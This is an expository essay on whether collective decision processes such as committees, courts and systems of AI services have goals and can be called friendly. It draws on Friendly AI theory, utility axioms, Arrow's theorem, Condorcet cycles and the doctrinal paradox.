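# Collective Decision Processes: Whether They Have Goals, and Whether They Can Be Called Friendly

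## What friendliness assumes about goals

In a collective decision process, several decision-makers arrive at one outcome. Committees vote, judges on a panel combine their opinions, buyers and sellers settle on a price, and groups of AI models pass work to one another until they produce an answer. Economists and political theorists have mostly asked whether such processes are fair or efficient. People who worry about very powerful AI ask whether a system is friendly, meaning that its goals, and so its effects, are good for people and stay good as the system changes itself. They usually picture one machine with one set of goals. It is unclear what "friendly" would mean if a superintelligence were a committee or a market, because it is unclear whether either has goals at all.

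### Friendliness as a property of goals

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" to mean the production of actions that benefit people and do not harm them, by systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He meant the term to describe outward behaviour, whatever mechanism produced it, but most of his text is about one mechanism, a goal system.

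Yudkowsky's reason is practical. A thermostat that turns on the heat at 72 degrees and the air conditioning at 74 steers a room towards 73. He counts this as goal-oriented behaviour because the device acts differently from different starting temperatures and brings the room to about the same condition. A mind does something similar with more machinery. It represents the world as it is and as it should be, and picks actions that it predicts will lead from the first to the second. An AI that always took the first option in alphabetical order would take actions that cancelled each other out, and if it could rewrite its own code it would soon wreck itself. Yudkowsky concedes that if choosing alphabetically did produce friendly behaviour, and went on producing it under self-modification, it would be an entirely acceptable design. But he knew of no way for a mind to act coherently except by modelling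 the world and the results of its actions. On this account goals are a means to friendly behaviour, and a system without them could in principle qualify as friendly, which matters a good deal for committees and markets.

Friendliness assumes a single goal system mainly because friendliness has to survive self-modification. Yudkowsky had in mind a "seed AI", a program with full access to its own source code that repeatedly improves itself. Such a program could delete any rule it had reason to delete, so prohibitions imposed from outside, like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, would not last. A feature persists only if the program would restore it after losing it, as it would restore a fast sorting algorithm that somebody had replaced with a slow one. Friendly goals are supposed to pass this test because a friendly AI that considered adding an unfriendly goal would predict unfriendly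 results, judge them by its current goals, and reject the new goal.

The 2001 argument depends on a single evaluator having the final say. In a committee that amends its own rules, the evaluators are the members, who may disagree about an amendment, and people with other views eventually replace them. The argument doesn't show that the committee's friendliness, if it had any, would survive repeated amendments. Yudkowsky did consider populations of AIs, in a table of comfortable and cautious assumptions. The comfortable assumption is that any major unfriendly act would require a majority vote of the AIs, while the cautious one is that a single unfriendly AI, possibly among millions, could do severe damage. Under both assumptions, friendliness is a property of the individual AIs, and the vote is at most a safeguard.

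Three years later, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) made the emphasis on a fixed target explicit. It lists among the tasks of Friendly AI maintaining "a well-specified abstract invariant" in a goal system that rewrites itself, which means that something about the goals has to stay the same while everything else changes. Choosing the wrong invariant would be disastrous, as in Yudkowsky's example of an AI that learns to make humans smile and ends up tiling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He also lists self-modifying systems that keep no constant target, such as directed evolution, among the easy ways to wipe out the human species. By that standard, a powerful collective whose aims drift would be suspect however well it behaved today.

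The AI's target was to come from humanity as a whole. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and would act where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky allowed that a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%. Where the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down, rather than guess. So even the theory of the single friendly machine includes a collective decision, which turns billions of people's wishes into one target.

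### Superintelligence made of many minds

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguished three possible forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans cannot do at all. A collective superintelligence is a system of many lesser minds that together far outperform any present individual or group across many general fields. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, adding members or organizing them better can improve such a system, which works best on tasks that split into parallel parts. Companies, governments and academic fields are similar systems that exist today.

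This definition concerns only performance, so a collective can meet it whatever it is trying to do, and even if it is not trying to do anything. The guide uses an example to show where an organization's intelligence lies. If somebody steals chewing gum from a Target store, an employee may step in, but no faster than any other person would. Any intelligence the company itself contributes was applied months or years earlier, when it designed the procedures and incentives that put an employee there, ready to respond. Finding the goals of such a system would therefore mean examining its procedures as well as what its employees want, and the two might differ.

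In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019) described comprehensive AI services, a design with superintelligent-level abilities but no unified agent in charge. Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a text or predicting whether people would approve of a plan, and one of the tasks is to develop new services. Together, the services could eventually automate everything people do, including AI research. The services can also produce systems that pursue goals in the world, but such systems do not drive the process.

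Drexler gave several reasons against treating a system of services as one large agent. There is no canonical way to add up the utilities of separate agents. Rational agents who interact can miss a Pareto improvement, a change that would make at least one of them better off and none worse off. Services may also be designed to work against each other, with one proposing plans and another criticizing them. A client can consult one without the other, which is impossible with a single mind. These reasons establish only that a system of services need not be an agent. Drexler conceded that a combination of services could implement a unitary agent, and he called the unintended emergence of troublesome agent-like behaviour "a real concern".

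### Utility functions and the four axioms

"Utility" has a technical meaning in that argument. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When results are uncertain, an expected-utility maximizer multiplies each possible outcome's utility by its probability, adds up the products for each action, and chooses the action with the highest total. Suppose a buyer assigns 1 to a concert ticket, 0.7 to a theatre ticket and 0 to a cinema ticket. An even chance of the concert ticket or the cinema ticket has an expected utility of 0.5, so the buyer would rather have the theatre ticket for certain.

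In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that utility numbers need not measure an inner feeling. They started only with preferences between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with their probabilities, and set conditions on those preferences that textbooks now usually give as four axioms.

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one, prefers the other, or is indifferent. Having no view is a different thing from indifference, and a small bonus brings out the difference. A buyer who is indifferent between the play and the concert will take the play with a free drink over the concert. A buyer who has not ranked them may still be stuck, and so may a committee in which every member has a veto.
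- Transitivity: an agent that prefers the concert to the play, and the play to the film, prefers the concert to the film. A group can fail here even when every member passes, and Kenneth Arrow's theorem shows how hard it is to design a voting rule that avoids the failure without some other fault.
- Continuity: if the play ranks between the concert and the film, then at some probability a chance of the concert, with the film as the consolation prize, is exactly as good as the play for certain. An agent for whom some outcome was infinitely bad would violate this, since no odds could make up for the risk.
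- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order alone. A buyer who prefers the concert to the play should also prefer "concert on heads, film on tails" to "play on heads, film on tails", because tails brings the same thing in both.

The theorem is that an agent satisfies all four conditions if and only if it ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. We can find the utilities from the agent's preferences between gambles. Suppose we give the concert, the buyer's best outcome, a utility of 1 and the film, the worst, a utility of 0. If the buyer finds the play exactly as good as a 70% chance of the concert and a 30% chance of the film, the play's utility is 0.7. The choice of 1 and 0 is arbitrary, because multiplying every utility by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to each, gives another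 function that describes the same preferences. One agent's 0.7 and another agent's 0.7 therefore have no common unit, which is one source of Drexler's difficulty about adding up.

The best-known argument that an agent should obey the axioms is the money pump, a series of trades, each of which the agent accepts, that brings it back to where it started with less money. Suppose a buyer has a preference cycle, preferring the concert to the play, the play to the film, and the film to the concert. Holding the concert ticket, the buyer pays a cent to swap it for the film ticket, another cent to swap that for the play ticket, and a third to get the concert ticket back. The buyer now has the same ticket and three cents less, and would accept the same trades again.

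The money pump works on someone who judges each trade separately, but a buyer who foresaw the whole round could refuse the first swap. This version exploits a cycle, so it supports transitivity but not the other three axioms. Even so, it is the usual starting point for the claim that capable AI systems will tend towards coherent preferences, meaning preferences that an expected-utility maximizer could have. The reasoning is that a system without such preferences wastes resources.

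### When a utility function is empty

We cannot check whether a competent collective is friendly by reading off its utility function unless we restrict what the function may look like. Drexler points out that an agent satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions if it never acts, if it acts only once and so has no second choice to contradict the first, or if it values all outcomes equally. The last case can be made to fit any system. If every outcome is assigned a utility of 5, every action has an expected utility of 5, so whatever the system does maximizes expected utility.

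That may seem like a cheat, and a critic could ask for a function that ranks the observed behaviour strictly above every alternative. Such a function always exists too. It rates whole histories instead of end results, assigning 1 to the history in which the system does exactly what it in fact does at every moment, and 0 to all others. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the example of a creature twitching on the ground, which by such a function perfectly maximizes its own twitching. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* draws the general lesson, as the AI researcher Rohin Shah had earlier, that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, so coherence does not logically require goals.

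Redescribing the outcomes in this way can make even the money pump victim's preferences consistent. The buyer's preferences form a cycle only because the concert ticket counts as the same outcome whether the alternative is the play or the film. If we instead treat getting the concert rather than the play and getting the concert rather than the film as two different outcomes, and do the same for the other tickets, there are six outcomes in three separate pairs. A function that gives 1 to the preferred member of each pair and 0 to the other then fits every choice. The three cents can also be redescribed, as the price of an enjoyable afternoon of swapping.

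Redescribing an outcome is sometimes fair. A guest who takes an apple from a full bowl but refuses the last one is being consistent, because taking the last apple is rude and therefore a different outcome. This redescription is acceptable because the guest's politeness also shows in other choices, and we would expect the same guest to leave the last slice of cake. But redescribing the buyer's outcome as "the concert rather than the film" has no connection with anything else the buyer does.

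People disagree about how much this weakens the case for expecting AI to have goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, grants that his argument is technically sound (every behaviour maximizes some utility function, but not every behaviour is goal-directed, so maximizing some function does not imply having a goal) but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. AI Impacts likewise finds in the coherence arguments a force towards goal-directed behaviour. The connection probably depends on resources. If an observer knows beforehand that the buyer cares how much money is left at the end of the day, then going round the cycle is plainly a loss, and a buyer who learns from losses will stop. But this conclusion relies on knowing that the buyer cares about money, since the axioms alone do not rule out the swapping.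 Shah's point still holds logically, and whether real systems come under pressure to care about resources depends on how people build and use them.

### Three questions to ask of a collective

An observer who knows the thermostat's goal can predict that it will heat the room at 60 degrees and cool it at 90, but can't use the twitching creature's utility function to predict a twitch before it happens. A goal is useful for judging friendliness only if, as with the thermostat, an observer can state it before seeing the choices, use it to predict choices correctly in new situations, and not revise it afterwards to fit them. Some formal definitions of agency exclude the trivial cases, but this rough test is enough to begin with.

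Yudkowsky imagines a planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters favour the right and the Sinisters the left, though both ultimately want fewer accidents. A friendly traffic controller would send cars to whichever side is safer. Suppose a controller has sent cars to the right for a year. Its record is consistent with minimizing accidents, with serving the Dexters, and with a function that simply rewards the actions on record. Then evidence arrives that the left is safer. A controller that minimizes accidents will switch and one that serves the Dexters will not, but we can't predict from the third function what the controller will do. People would have grounds to trust the controller with something larger only if it switched.

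If a committee takes the controller's place, there are three separate questions to answer: whether the committee has a goal that predicts its choices, whose goal it is, and whether that goal is good for people. If Dexters and Sinisters take control on alternate days, the committee may well have no such goal, although every member has one. If the chair decides everything, the committee's goal is the chair's, so it is just as steady. A committee whose members all wanted fast traffic, no matter how many people died, would have a single, shared goal and be thoroughly unfriendly.

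Even if a collective decision process has no goal, people may still be safe. Yudkowsky was interested in results, and would have accepted the alphabetical chooser if it had worked. A committee without a goal could do only good for years. But it is hard to say why anyone should expect this to continue, since the usual reason is that the system has a good goal.

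## A committee that decides by majority vote

Ann, Ben and Carol sit on a committee that must adopt plan A, B or C. Ann ranks the plans A, B, C; Ben ranks them B, C, A; and Carol ranks them C, A, B. Each member values a first choice at 10, a second choice at 5 and a third choice at 0, and loses 1 whenever the committee changes its plan. Each member has a consistent utility function, so if the committee turns out to have no goal, the reason can't be that its members' own preferences are inconsistent.

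The committee starts with plan A and takes three votes.

| Proposal | In favour | Ann | Ben | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace A with C | Ben, Carol | −11 | +4 | +4 |
| Replace C with B | Ann, Ben | +4 | +4 | −11 |
| Replace B with A | Ann, Carol | +4 | −11 | +4 |
| Total | | −3 | −3 | −3 |

At the end, the committee has plan A again and each member has lost 3. Unlike the ticket buyer in the money pump, no member has cyclic preferences. Two members gained from each vote.

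An observer who knows the three rankings can predict all of these votes. No single ranking of the plans fits them, because it would have to put A above B, B above C and C above A. A committee can therefore be predictable without having a goal, and forecasting its behaviour requires studying the members and the voting rule.

The ticket buyer could escape by looking ahead, and the committee can too, up to a point. Suppose all three members know that only these three votes are scheduled. The last one would pass, so voting for B in the second means going back to A and paying for two more changes. Ben and Carol would rather keep C, so they vote B down. The committee moves to C and stops there. If only the first two votes are scheduled, the same reasoning keeps the committee at A. Looking ahead saves the committee money, but its final plan then depends on how many votes somebody has scheduled.

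The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785, and an option that beats every other option in head-to-head votes is now called a Condorcet winner. Ann, Ben and Carol's votes don't produce one. Condorcet's discovery was then forgotten. According to *Public Choice* (2024), a retrospective on the study of politics with economic tools, the economist Duncan Black took up the problem in the 1940s and was surprised to find that only two people had worked out any of the elementary logic. They were Condorcet and Charles Dodgson, the Oxford logician who wrote as Lewis Carroll.

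### Arrow's theorem

Majority rule might simply be a bad rule. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow considered every rule that takes the members' rankings and returns a ranking for the group. The version of his theorem now in textbooks has five conditions. The rule must work for any rankings the members might hold. It must return a complete and transitive ranking, though ties are allowed. If every member prefers one option to another, the group must rank it higher too. The group's order for two options may depend only on how the members order those two, a condition called "independence of irrelevant alternatives". Finally, no member may be a dictator, someone whose every strict preference automatically becomes the group's.

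Arrow proved that with three or more options and a finite number of members, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority rule meets all of them except the requirement of a transitive ranking. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) restates the theorem to show that every rule meeting the other conditions fails in this same way, by producing a cycle (possibly with ties) for some set of ballots.

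The proof starts by calling a group of members decisive if, whenever they all prefer one option to another, the collective ranking does too, whatever the other members prefer. The whole committee is decisive by the unanimity condition. *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022) sets out the argument in two steps, which together shrink the decisive group until one person is left.

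The first step shows that a group that gets its way on one pair of options gets its way on every pair. Suppose the collective ranking puts A above B when the group's members all prefer A and everyone else prefers B. Now let the group's members rank the options A, B, C, while everyone else puts B first and orders A and C however they like. The collective ranking puts A above B by assumption and B above C because everybody agrees on that, so by transitivity it puts A above C. Only the group's members were sure to prefer A to C, and by independence the position of B can't affect that comparison, so the group gets its way on A over C whatever the others prefer. Similar arguments extend its power to every pair.

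The second step shows that a decisive group of two or more always contains a smaller decisive group. Suppose Ann and Ben are decisive together, and the three members have the rankings from the example. Ann and Ben both prefer B to C, so the collective ranking must put B above C. If it also puts A above C, which only Ann prefers, then by the first step Ann is decisive alone. If it doesn't, C is at least level with A, so B is above A. Only Ben prefers B to A, so Ben is decisive alone. For a larger group, we split it in two, give one part Ann's ranking and the other Ben's, and give everyone outside the group Carol's. Repeating this leaves a single decisive member, who is a dictator.

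When a committee chooses among three or more options, no rule that uses only rankings can meet the other conditions and always produce the ranking of outcomes that a goal requires. A given rule may still work for most sets of ballots, and a committee that gives up one of the conditions can always get a ranking. For example, it could make Ann dictator and adopt her ranking, in which case its goal would be Ann's.

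It can also give up independence, for instance by using the Borda count, in which each ballot gives 2 points to the first of three options, 1 to the second and none to the third. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, give the example of an electorate in which 60% rank the options A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. With a hundred voters, B wins the Borda count by 140 points to A's 120, although 60 voters prefer A to B. Suppose the 40 then come to think less of C and rank the options B, A, C. A's score rises to 160 and A wins, though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. At any given moment a committee that uses the Borda count has a ranking, and if the list of options and the members' opinions were fixed, we could reasonably treat that ranking as its goal. But somebody can change how the committee ranks two options by persuading members to think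 less of a third that had no chance of winning.

### Asking for less than a ranking

A committee may not need to rank all its options to choose one, so several theorists have asked what happens if the group's preferences only have to be somewhat orderly.

In a 1969 paper, Allan Gibbard required only strict preferences to be transitive. The collective could then be indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, and still prefer A to C. With this weaker requirement, the other conditions lead to an oligarchy instead of a dictator. An oligarchy is a group that gets its way whenever its members agree, and any member can stop the collective from ranking an option above one that member prefers. If a committee needs unanimity for every change, all its members together form an oligarchy.

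In 1972, Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein required even less, only that the group's strict preferences never form a cycle. They also required the rule to be responsive, meaning that a tie between two options breaks as soon as one member moves towards either. They showed that in a group of four or more, some member must then have a veto.

Our smaller committee shows why a veto removes cycles. Suppose any change needs a majority that includes Ann. The committee will move from C to B with Ben's support, and from B to A with Carol's, but it won't leave A because Ann won't agree to it. Ann would have to support every step of a cycle, which would require her own preferences to form a cycle. She can't force a change alone (a direct move from C to A fails by two votes to one), but a committee that votes on every possible change will end at her favourite plan wherever it starts. An outsider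 who watched it for long enough could well conclude that the committee wanted A.

We might set aside collective preferences and look only at what the committee picks from each list of options. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) takes this approach, starting from a result of the economist Amartya Sen. With finitely many options, choices look like those of Arrow's rational individual only if they satisfy two conditions. The first, contraction consistency, requires that an option chosen from a list is still chosen after other options are removed. Ann, Ben and Carol violate this condition. If they pick A from all three plans, they should still pick A when only A and C remain, but C wins that vote by two to one. The same problem arises if they pick B or C. The second condition, expansion consistency, requires that an option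 chosen from each of two lists is also chosen from the combined list. The paper's theorems show that even weakened versions of this condition, which looks more harmless than the first, put significant limits on voting rules.

### Agendas and strategic votes

When majority preferences form a cycle, the order of voting determines the outcome. If the committee votes on two of its three plans and then puts the winner against the third, the third plan always wins. A beats B and then loses to C, B beats C and then loses to A, and C beats A and then loses to B. A chair who knows the rankings can get any of the plans adopted by saving it for the final vote.

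Richard McKelvey studied committees that vote on proposals with two or more dimensions, such as spending on roads and spending on schools, where each member prefers proposals closer to their own ideal. He proved in 1976 that a chair who sets the agenda can lead such a committee from any proposal to any other through a series of majority votes, unless there is a proposal that no other can beat. In a simpler example, Ann chairs a committee that has split a budget of 100 almost equally, with 33 for Ann, 33 for Ben and 34 for Carol. She proposes 60 for herself, none for Ben and 40 for Carol, and Carol votes with her. She then proposes 98 for herself and 1 for each of the others, and Ben votes with her because he would otherwise get nothing.

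This requires a chair who can make unlimited proposals and members who vote on each one without anticipating the next. Carol would have voted against the first proposal if she had foreseen the second, and many real assemblies restrict who may propose what, and when. Still, an observer who saw only the final vote would learn what Ann wanted and very little about what the committee wanted.

The members can be strategic too. Suppose the committee votes on B against C, then on the winner against A. If everyone votes honestly, B wins the first round and A the second, which is Ben's worst outcome. If Ben votes for C in the first round, C wins both rounds and he gets his second choice. In the 1970s Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if at least three options can win and the rule picks a single winner without using chance, then either there is a dictator or some member will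 sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences. *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2018) proves this by shrinking decisive groups, the same method used to prove Arrow's theorem. Strategic voting makes goals harder to infer from votes, since a member like Ben may vote for C over B while preferring B.

### Shared dimensions and comparable ratings

Black found one condition under which majority rule works properly. Suppose the plans differ only in cost, with A the cheapest and C the most expensive. Carol's original ranking is then rather odd, since she likes the most expensive plan best and the cheapest second. If she ranks them C, B, A instead, everyone's preferences are single-peaked, meaning each member has a favourite point on a common line and likes plans less the further they lie from it on either side. B now beats both others and C beats A, so the committee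 ranks them B, C, A.

That ranking is Ben's, because Ben is in the middle. Black showed that when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority preferences are transitive and the median voter's favourite beats every other option. So a committee can have a goal that predicts its choices, and we can say whose it is. But that goal depends on who the members are. If Ann resigned and someone with Carol's new ranking replaced her, the median would move and the committee would want C, even though the rules and Ben's opinions had stayed the same.

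The other way out is to collect ratings that are comparable between people, so that Ann's 5 means as much as Ben's 5, rather than only rankings. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to rules that use such ratings. In the original example each plan has a total value of 15, and every change reduces the members' combined value by 3, so a committee that maximized the total would never move. Suppose Ann values B at 9 instead of 5. Her ranking is the same and the majority preferences still form a cycle, but B's total rises to 19, which gives the committee a clear reason to adopt it.

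Arrow at first thought it meaningless to compare different people's utilities, though he later became more sympathetic to rating systems. John Harsanyi argued from choices under risk that utilities should be added up, but his argument does not by itself supply a common unit for measuring them. In practice, Ann may also say 9 when she means 5. Gibbard's version of the manipulation theorem covers ratings as well as rankings.

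### How often majorities go in circles

If three members ranked three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible sets of ballots, or 5.6%, would produce a cycle. For a very large electorate the figure is about 8.8%, and it rises steeply with the number of options. But real voters don't rank at random, and the surveys find fewer cycles in most political elections than random ranking would produce.

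The widest international evidence comes from Barbaro and Kurella, who used surveys taken after 253 elections in 59 countries. About 424,000 respondents had rated parties or presidential candidates on an 11-point scale, and the researchers turned these ratings into rankings and compared every pair of parties or candidates. They found no cycle that left any of the 212 parliamentary elections without a winner. They found one among the 41 presidential elections, in Peru in 2011, but it disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups. They also looked for cycles lower in the order and found 5 among 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates.

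Their explanation is a loose version of Black's. Hardly any electorate is strictly single-peaked, since with enough voters nearly every possible ranking turns up. But few people rank the middle party last, and that is usually enough to prevent a cycle. In the 2017 Dutch election, two of the pairwise results among three parties had margins of only 8 and 15 respondents out of 938. Reversing both results would have created a cycle. Only about 5% of respondents held the one ranking that pushes both results in the required direction, so random variation in the sample almost never produced a cycle.

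Results from actual ranked ballots are similar. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, found a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 American elections, 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and all 328 Australian ones. Both American exceptions were cycles. In a Minneapolis council race in 2021, Cam Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73 votes, Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 15, and Arab beat Gordon by 225. Worlobah took the seat under instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest candidate and transfers that candidate's votes. Three established methods for breaking cycles would also elect Worlobah, while Todd and Volić's new method would elect Arab. Their method agreed with the older ones in only six of the 16 American and Scottish elections without a Condorcet winner, so the outcome of such elections can depend on the method chosen.

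Committees are much smaller than electorates, and the evidence from small polls is less reassuring. Todd and Volić also examined 22,309 polls from a free online voting service, and only 73.62% had a Condorcet winner. Those with a winner averaged 33 ballots and 9 options. Some of the rest will have been ties rather than cycles, since ties are common in small groups. But Andrew Myers, who runs the service, found cycles in an earlier set of its polls, in 17% of those with at least 10 votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100 and 1.2% of those with at least 300.

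The subject matter also seems to matter. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), 86% of a varied collection of elections had an option that beat all the others, but only 37% of elections built from rankings of cities did. Another 28% of the city elections had an option that never lost. In the remaining 35%, every city lost to some other city, which requires a cycle. Cities are probably harder to place on one line than political parties because people can compare them on rent, weather and many other things.

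A national electorate choosing between parties will almost always have a consistent majority preference, at least about which party comes first, but a board of ten people choosing between nine unrelated projects quite often won't. Board members can also add projects to the list, so a member who dislikes the leading project may be able to invent a rival that completes a cycle of majority preferences.

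### Whether a group should be rational at all

So far we have assumed that a group ought to have a ranking. The economist James Buchanan objected to that assumption in 1954, three years after Arrow's book. The economics blogger DBx (2017), in *Quotation of the Day…*, quotes him as writing that voting and the market rest on a "philosophy of individualism which presumes no social utility". Buchanan and Gordon Tullock later developed the point in *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*. They treated the individual participants as the only real decision-makers, rather than treating the group as the decision-maker and scoring its choices against some social goal. On their view, only Ann, Ben and Carol reason, so a cycle is not a flaw in the committee's reasoning.

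Buchanan saw some good in cycles. A post at Econlib (2013), an economics website, reports his view that if majority voting ever settled on a stable outcome, the losing side would be stuck with it permanently. The example supports this view if changing plans is free. If plan A stays in place permanently, Ann gets 10 in every period, Carol 5 and Ben nothing. If the committee keeps cycling through the plans, each of them averages 5, so Ben is better off. But if the committee cannot undo plan A, voting again next year does not help Ben.

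Economists still disagree about whether the objection defeats Arrow. A defender of Buchanan at Econlib grants that neither democracy nor markets produce a coherent ordering and sees no reason why they should. Denis (2017), in *The Austrians and the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, argues that Buchanan's critique is faulty and that nobody has made a compelling case for exempting markets from the theorem. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, partly agrees with Buchanan. He argues that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims or norms, which is also why the guest who leaves the last apple is being sensible. Buchanan may well be right that a group needs no ranking of its own, but Sen also proves an extension of Arrow's theorem in which an impossibility remains without any condition of social rationality.

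If he is right, a committee can be neither friendly nor unfriendly in the sense of having goals that are good or bad for people. Its members still have goals, and its decisions still have effects. The loss of 3 in the example is still a valid objection, even without a social utility, because Ann, Ben and Carol are each worse off by their own reckoning.

A committee can choose a dangerous plan even when every member means well, so checking the members one by one is not enough to show that the committee is safe. Suppose all three members want what is good for people but disagree about how to achieve it. A fourth plan, D, is plan B with a dangerous defect, and each member ranks it immediately below B. Ann now ranks the plans A, B, D, C, Ben ranks them B, D, C, A, and Carol ranks them C, A, B, D. Starting from B, Ann and Carol vote to move to A, then Ben and Carol vote to move to C, and then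 Ann and Ben vote to move to D. The committee has replaced a sound plan with a dangerous version of it that all three members think is worse. They could prevent this with a rule against adopting any plan when everyone prefers another available one, and they could agree on that rule without agreeing on a goal.

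## A court that votes on reasons and on the verdict

A committee choosing between plans doesn't have to give its reasons, but a court usually has to publish reasons that support its verdict. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. The judges vote as follows.

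| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge applies the law correctly. But in three separate votes, each two to one, the court finds that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant is not liable. A different pair of judges makes up each majority.

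Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, because the result depends on whether the court counts votes on the legal issues or on the verdict. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, call the general problem a discursive dilemma, since it can arise in any group that discusses connected questions and wants consistent answers.

The US Supreme Court faced the paradox in *Pennsylvania v. Union Gas* (1989). A gas company wanted the state of Pennsylvania to share the cost of cleaning up pollution. It could sue the state only if Congress had clearly made states liable and the Constitution allowed Congress to do so. Five of the nine justices said yes to each question, but only four said yes to both, so Pennsylvania would have won if every justice had followed their own reasoning to a verdict. Justice Byron White thought that Congress had not made states liable, but he accepted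 the majority's answer that it had. He then answered yes to the constitutional question and voted for the company, which won five to four. Justices had deferred like this in only one of the more than 150 earlier Supreme Court cases in which they could have, in 1971.

The order of the questions matters even more when a group answers them months apart. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, and in September has to decide whether to cut other spending. Suppose its three leaders agree that keeping both promises would require cutting other spending. The first wants only the tax cut, the second wants only the defence spending, and the third wants both and accepts the spending cuts. If the party keeps its promises, it has to announce spending cuts that two of its three leaders oppose. If it had first ruled out those cuts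 and then promised lower taxes, it would have had to reject the defence spending, which two of the three support.

### List and Pettit's theorem

Other voting rules besides majority voting have this problem too. List and Pettit consider groups of two or more people who judge at least two independent claims, such as "there was a contract" and "there was a breach", along with the claim that both are true and the claim that they are not both true. They assume that each member's judgments are complete (for every claim, the member accepts either it or its negation), consistent (the member never accepts both) and deductively closed (the member accepts whatever follows from the claims they accept). They set three conditions for a rule that turns the members' judgments into the group's.

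- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of such judgments.
- Anonymity: if members swap judgments with one another, the result stays the same, so nobody's opinion has special weight.
- Systematicity: the group's answer on each claim depends only on the members' answers on that claim, and depends on them in the same way for every claim. If two votes out of three establish a contract, two out of three also establish a breach.

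The theorem is that no rule meeting these conditions always gives the group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

The contract case contains most of the proof. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, so the court must treat claims with equal support alike. Three claims have two supporters each: that there was a contract, that there was a breach, and that there were not both. The court must therefore accept all three or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept that there were both a contract and a breach. This implies that there was a contract, which the court has declined to accept.

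For a larger court with an odd number of judges, we can add judges in pairs, one who accepts that there was a contract and a breach and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three claims, so the argument still holds. A court with an even number of judges can split equally over whether there was both a contract and a breach, and the rule must then accept both answers or neither.

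Arrow's theorem concerns rankings of options, whereas List and Pettit's concerns yes-or-no judgments that have to fit together logically. Ann, Ben and Carol could disagree about plans A, B and C without any of them being mistaken. But a court that finds a contract and a breach and still denies liability has made a mistake, whatever the facts are. List and Pettit's conditions are also stricter than Arrow's in two ways. Anonymity rules out giving any member extra weight, whereas Arrow ruled out only a dictator. Systematicity requires a rule to treat every claim alike, whereas Arrow's independence condition lets it treat different pairs of options differently. The usual way to avoid the impossibility is to drop systematicity and let the votes on some claims decide others.

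### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

Under the premise-based procedure, the judges vote on whether there was a contract and whether it was breached, and the court deduces its verdict from the results. It finds the defendant liable, although two of the three judges disagree. Under the conclusion-based procedure, each judge works out a verdict and the court counts only the verdicts. It finds the defendant not liable but has no collective reason to offer. To give one, it would have to deny either that there was a contract or that it was breached. Most of the judges accept each of these, and the votes on liability don't show which one to deny.

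The premise-based procedure can even produce a verdict that every voter opposes. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to buy it only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss. The first worker doubts that the guard would work, the second doubts that the danger is serious, and the third can't bear the loss. Each accepts the other two points, so every point passes by two votes to one and the workers give up the pay rise, although all three oppose doing so.

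The procedure also requires agreement on which claims are the premises. Most people would infer the verdict from whether there was a contract and whether it was breached. But a judge who feels surer of the verdict than of either issue might start from the belief that the defendant isn't liable and infer that there was no contract or no breach.

The two procedures tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each judge has a 70% chance of being right about each issue, independently of everything else. If there was both a contract and a breach, the court finds the defendant liable about 61% of the time under the premise-based procedure and just under half the time under the conclusion-based one. If there was neither, it clears the defendant about 95% of the time under the premise-based procedure and about 98% under the conclusion-based one. The court finds against the defendant under the premise-based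 procedure whenever it would under the conclusion-based one, and sometimes when it wouldn't, because any majority for liability is also a majority for each premise.

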